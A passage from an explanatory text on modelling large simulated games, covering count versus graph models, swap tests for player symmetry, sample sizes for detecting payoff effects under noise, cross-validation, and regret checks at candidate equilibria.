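In the first game, the count model does worst when the four neighbours choose A and nobody else does. The true effect is 0.8, but the model estimates only 0.036, which is four times the average effect. In the second game, the graph omits nearly all of the total effect. A count model therefore suits games with many weak effects of about equal size, while a graph is better for a few strong effects if the omitted ones have a small total.

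The count model's error in the first game disappears when all the other players use the same mixture, as it did for the three players in a circle. The error matters only if the four neighbours behave differently from the rest. This may partly explain why roles did nearly as well as a graph at the sparse end of Li and Wellman's criminal-network experiment.

An analyst can also combine the two approaches by recording the four neighbours' choices individually and recording only how many of the other 95 players choose each action. This is exact in the first game. Each player's table has $2^5 \times 96 = 3{,}072$ entries, compared with 32 for the graph alone, but a regression on the count would need far fewer numbers.

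### Checks an analyst can run

The most direct test of symmetry is to swap two players' strategies in the simulator. If the players are interchangeable, their expected payoffs swap too, and no other player's payoff changes. Ham proves that a game is fully symmetric exactly when it passes this test for every pair of players in every profile. The analyst only needs to test a set of swaps that can be combined to produce every reordering of the players. With 100 players, the analyst can test swaps between player 1 and each of the other 99 instead of all 4,950 pairs.

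A large game has too many profiles to test them all, so the analyst tests a sample, preferably near a candidate equilibrium. With noise of 0.22 per run, as in Li and Wellman's tests, the analyst needs about 155 runs before the swap and 155 after it to estimate a payoff change to within 0.05, at two standard errors. If the simulator allows it, swapping the players' random draws along with their strategies removes much of this noise. In the auction, two bidders who swap both their bidding fractions and their private values should swap payoffs exactly, except when bids tie.

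The way a swap fails shows what to change in the model. If swapping the strategies of players 2 and 3 changes player 1's payoff, the model needs more roles or a graph. If swaps never change the other players' payoffs, but the two swapped players don't exchange payoffs, the number of players choosing each strategy is still a sufficient input, but the players need different payoff functions, as with commuters who value their time differently.

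Checking symmetry with swaps also avoids the programming mistake of applying a reordering in the wrong direction, because a swap is the same in both directions. Ham points out that a 1986 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin makes this mistake in its definition of symmetry. With three or more players, that definition holds only if all players also have identical payoffs in every profile, so a program using it would fail to recognize the commuters' game as symmetric.

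The test for links described earlier, which changes one player's strategy at a time, needs many runs when the effects are weak. At the same noise level, measuring a payoff change to within 0.001 takes about 387,000 runs before the change and as many after it. Changing all 95 distant players at once and measuring the total effect to within 0.095 takes about 43 runs before and 43 after. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the total, so the test is worth repeating with random subsets of the players.

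Cross-validation lets an analyst compare rival models using existing data. The analyst fits each model to some of the queries and measures how well it predicts the payoffs in the rest. Wellman and colleagues report that Jordan and Wellman used the method in 2009 to choose between models of empirical games, for instance to decide whether two strategies were similar enough to merge their samples. It also helps choose the size of a neighbourhood, because adding a useless neighbour tends to worsen predictions of new data.

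The split should keep all the payoffs from one query together, because they may share the same noise. Noise also sets a floor on the measured prediction error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.22, even a perfect model has a mean squared error of about 0.048. A model that scores 0.050 therefore has a typical error, excluding noise, of about 0.04. This is an average over the sampled profiles, so the error could still be large for one player or near an equilibrium that the sample barely covers.

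Sampling from a candidate equilibrium in the full simulator measures its regret without relying on the model's payoffs, but the analyst has to test deviations by more than one player in each role. In the toll example, testing only a driver who values time at 30 pence a minute would show no regret, although a driver who values it at 40 pence could gain by always taking the toll road.
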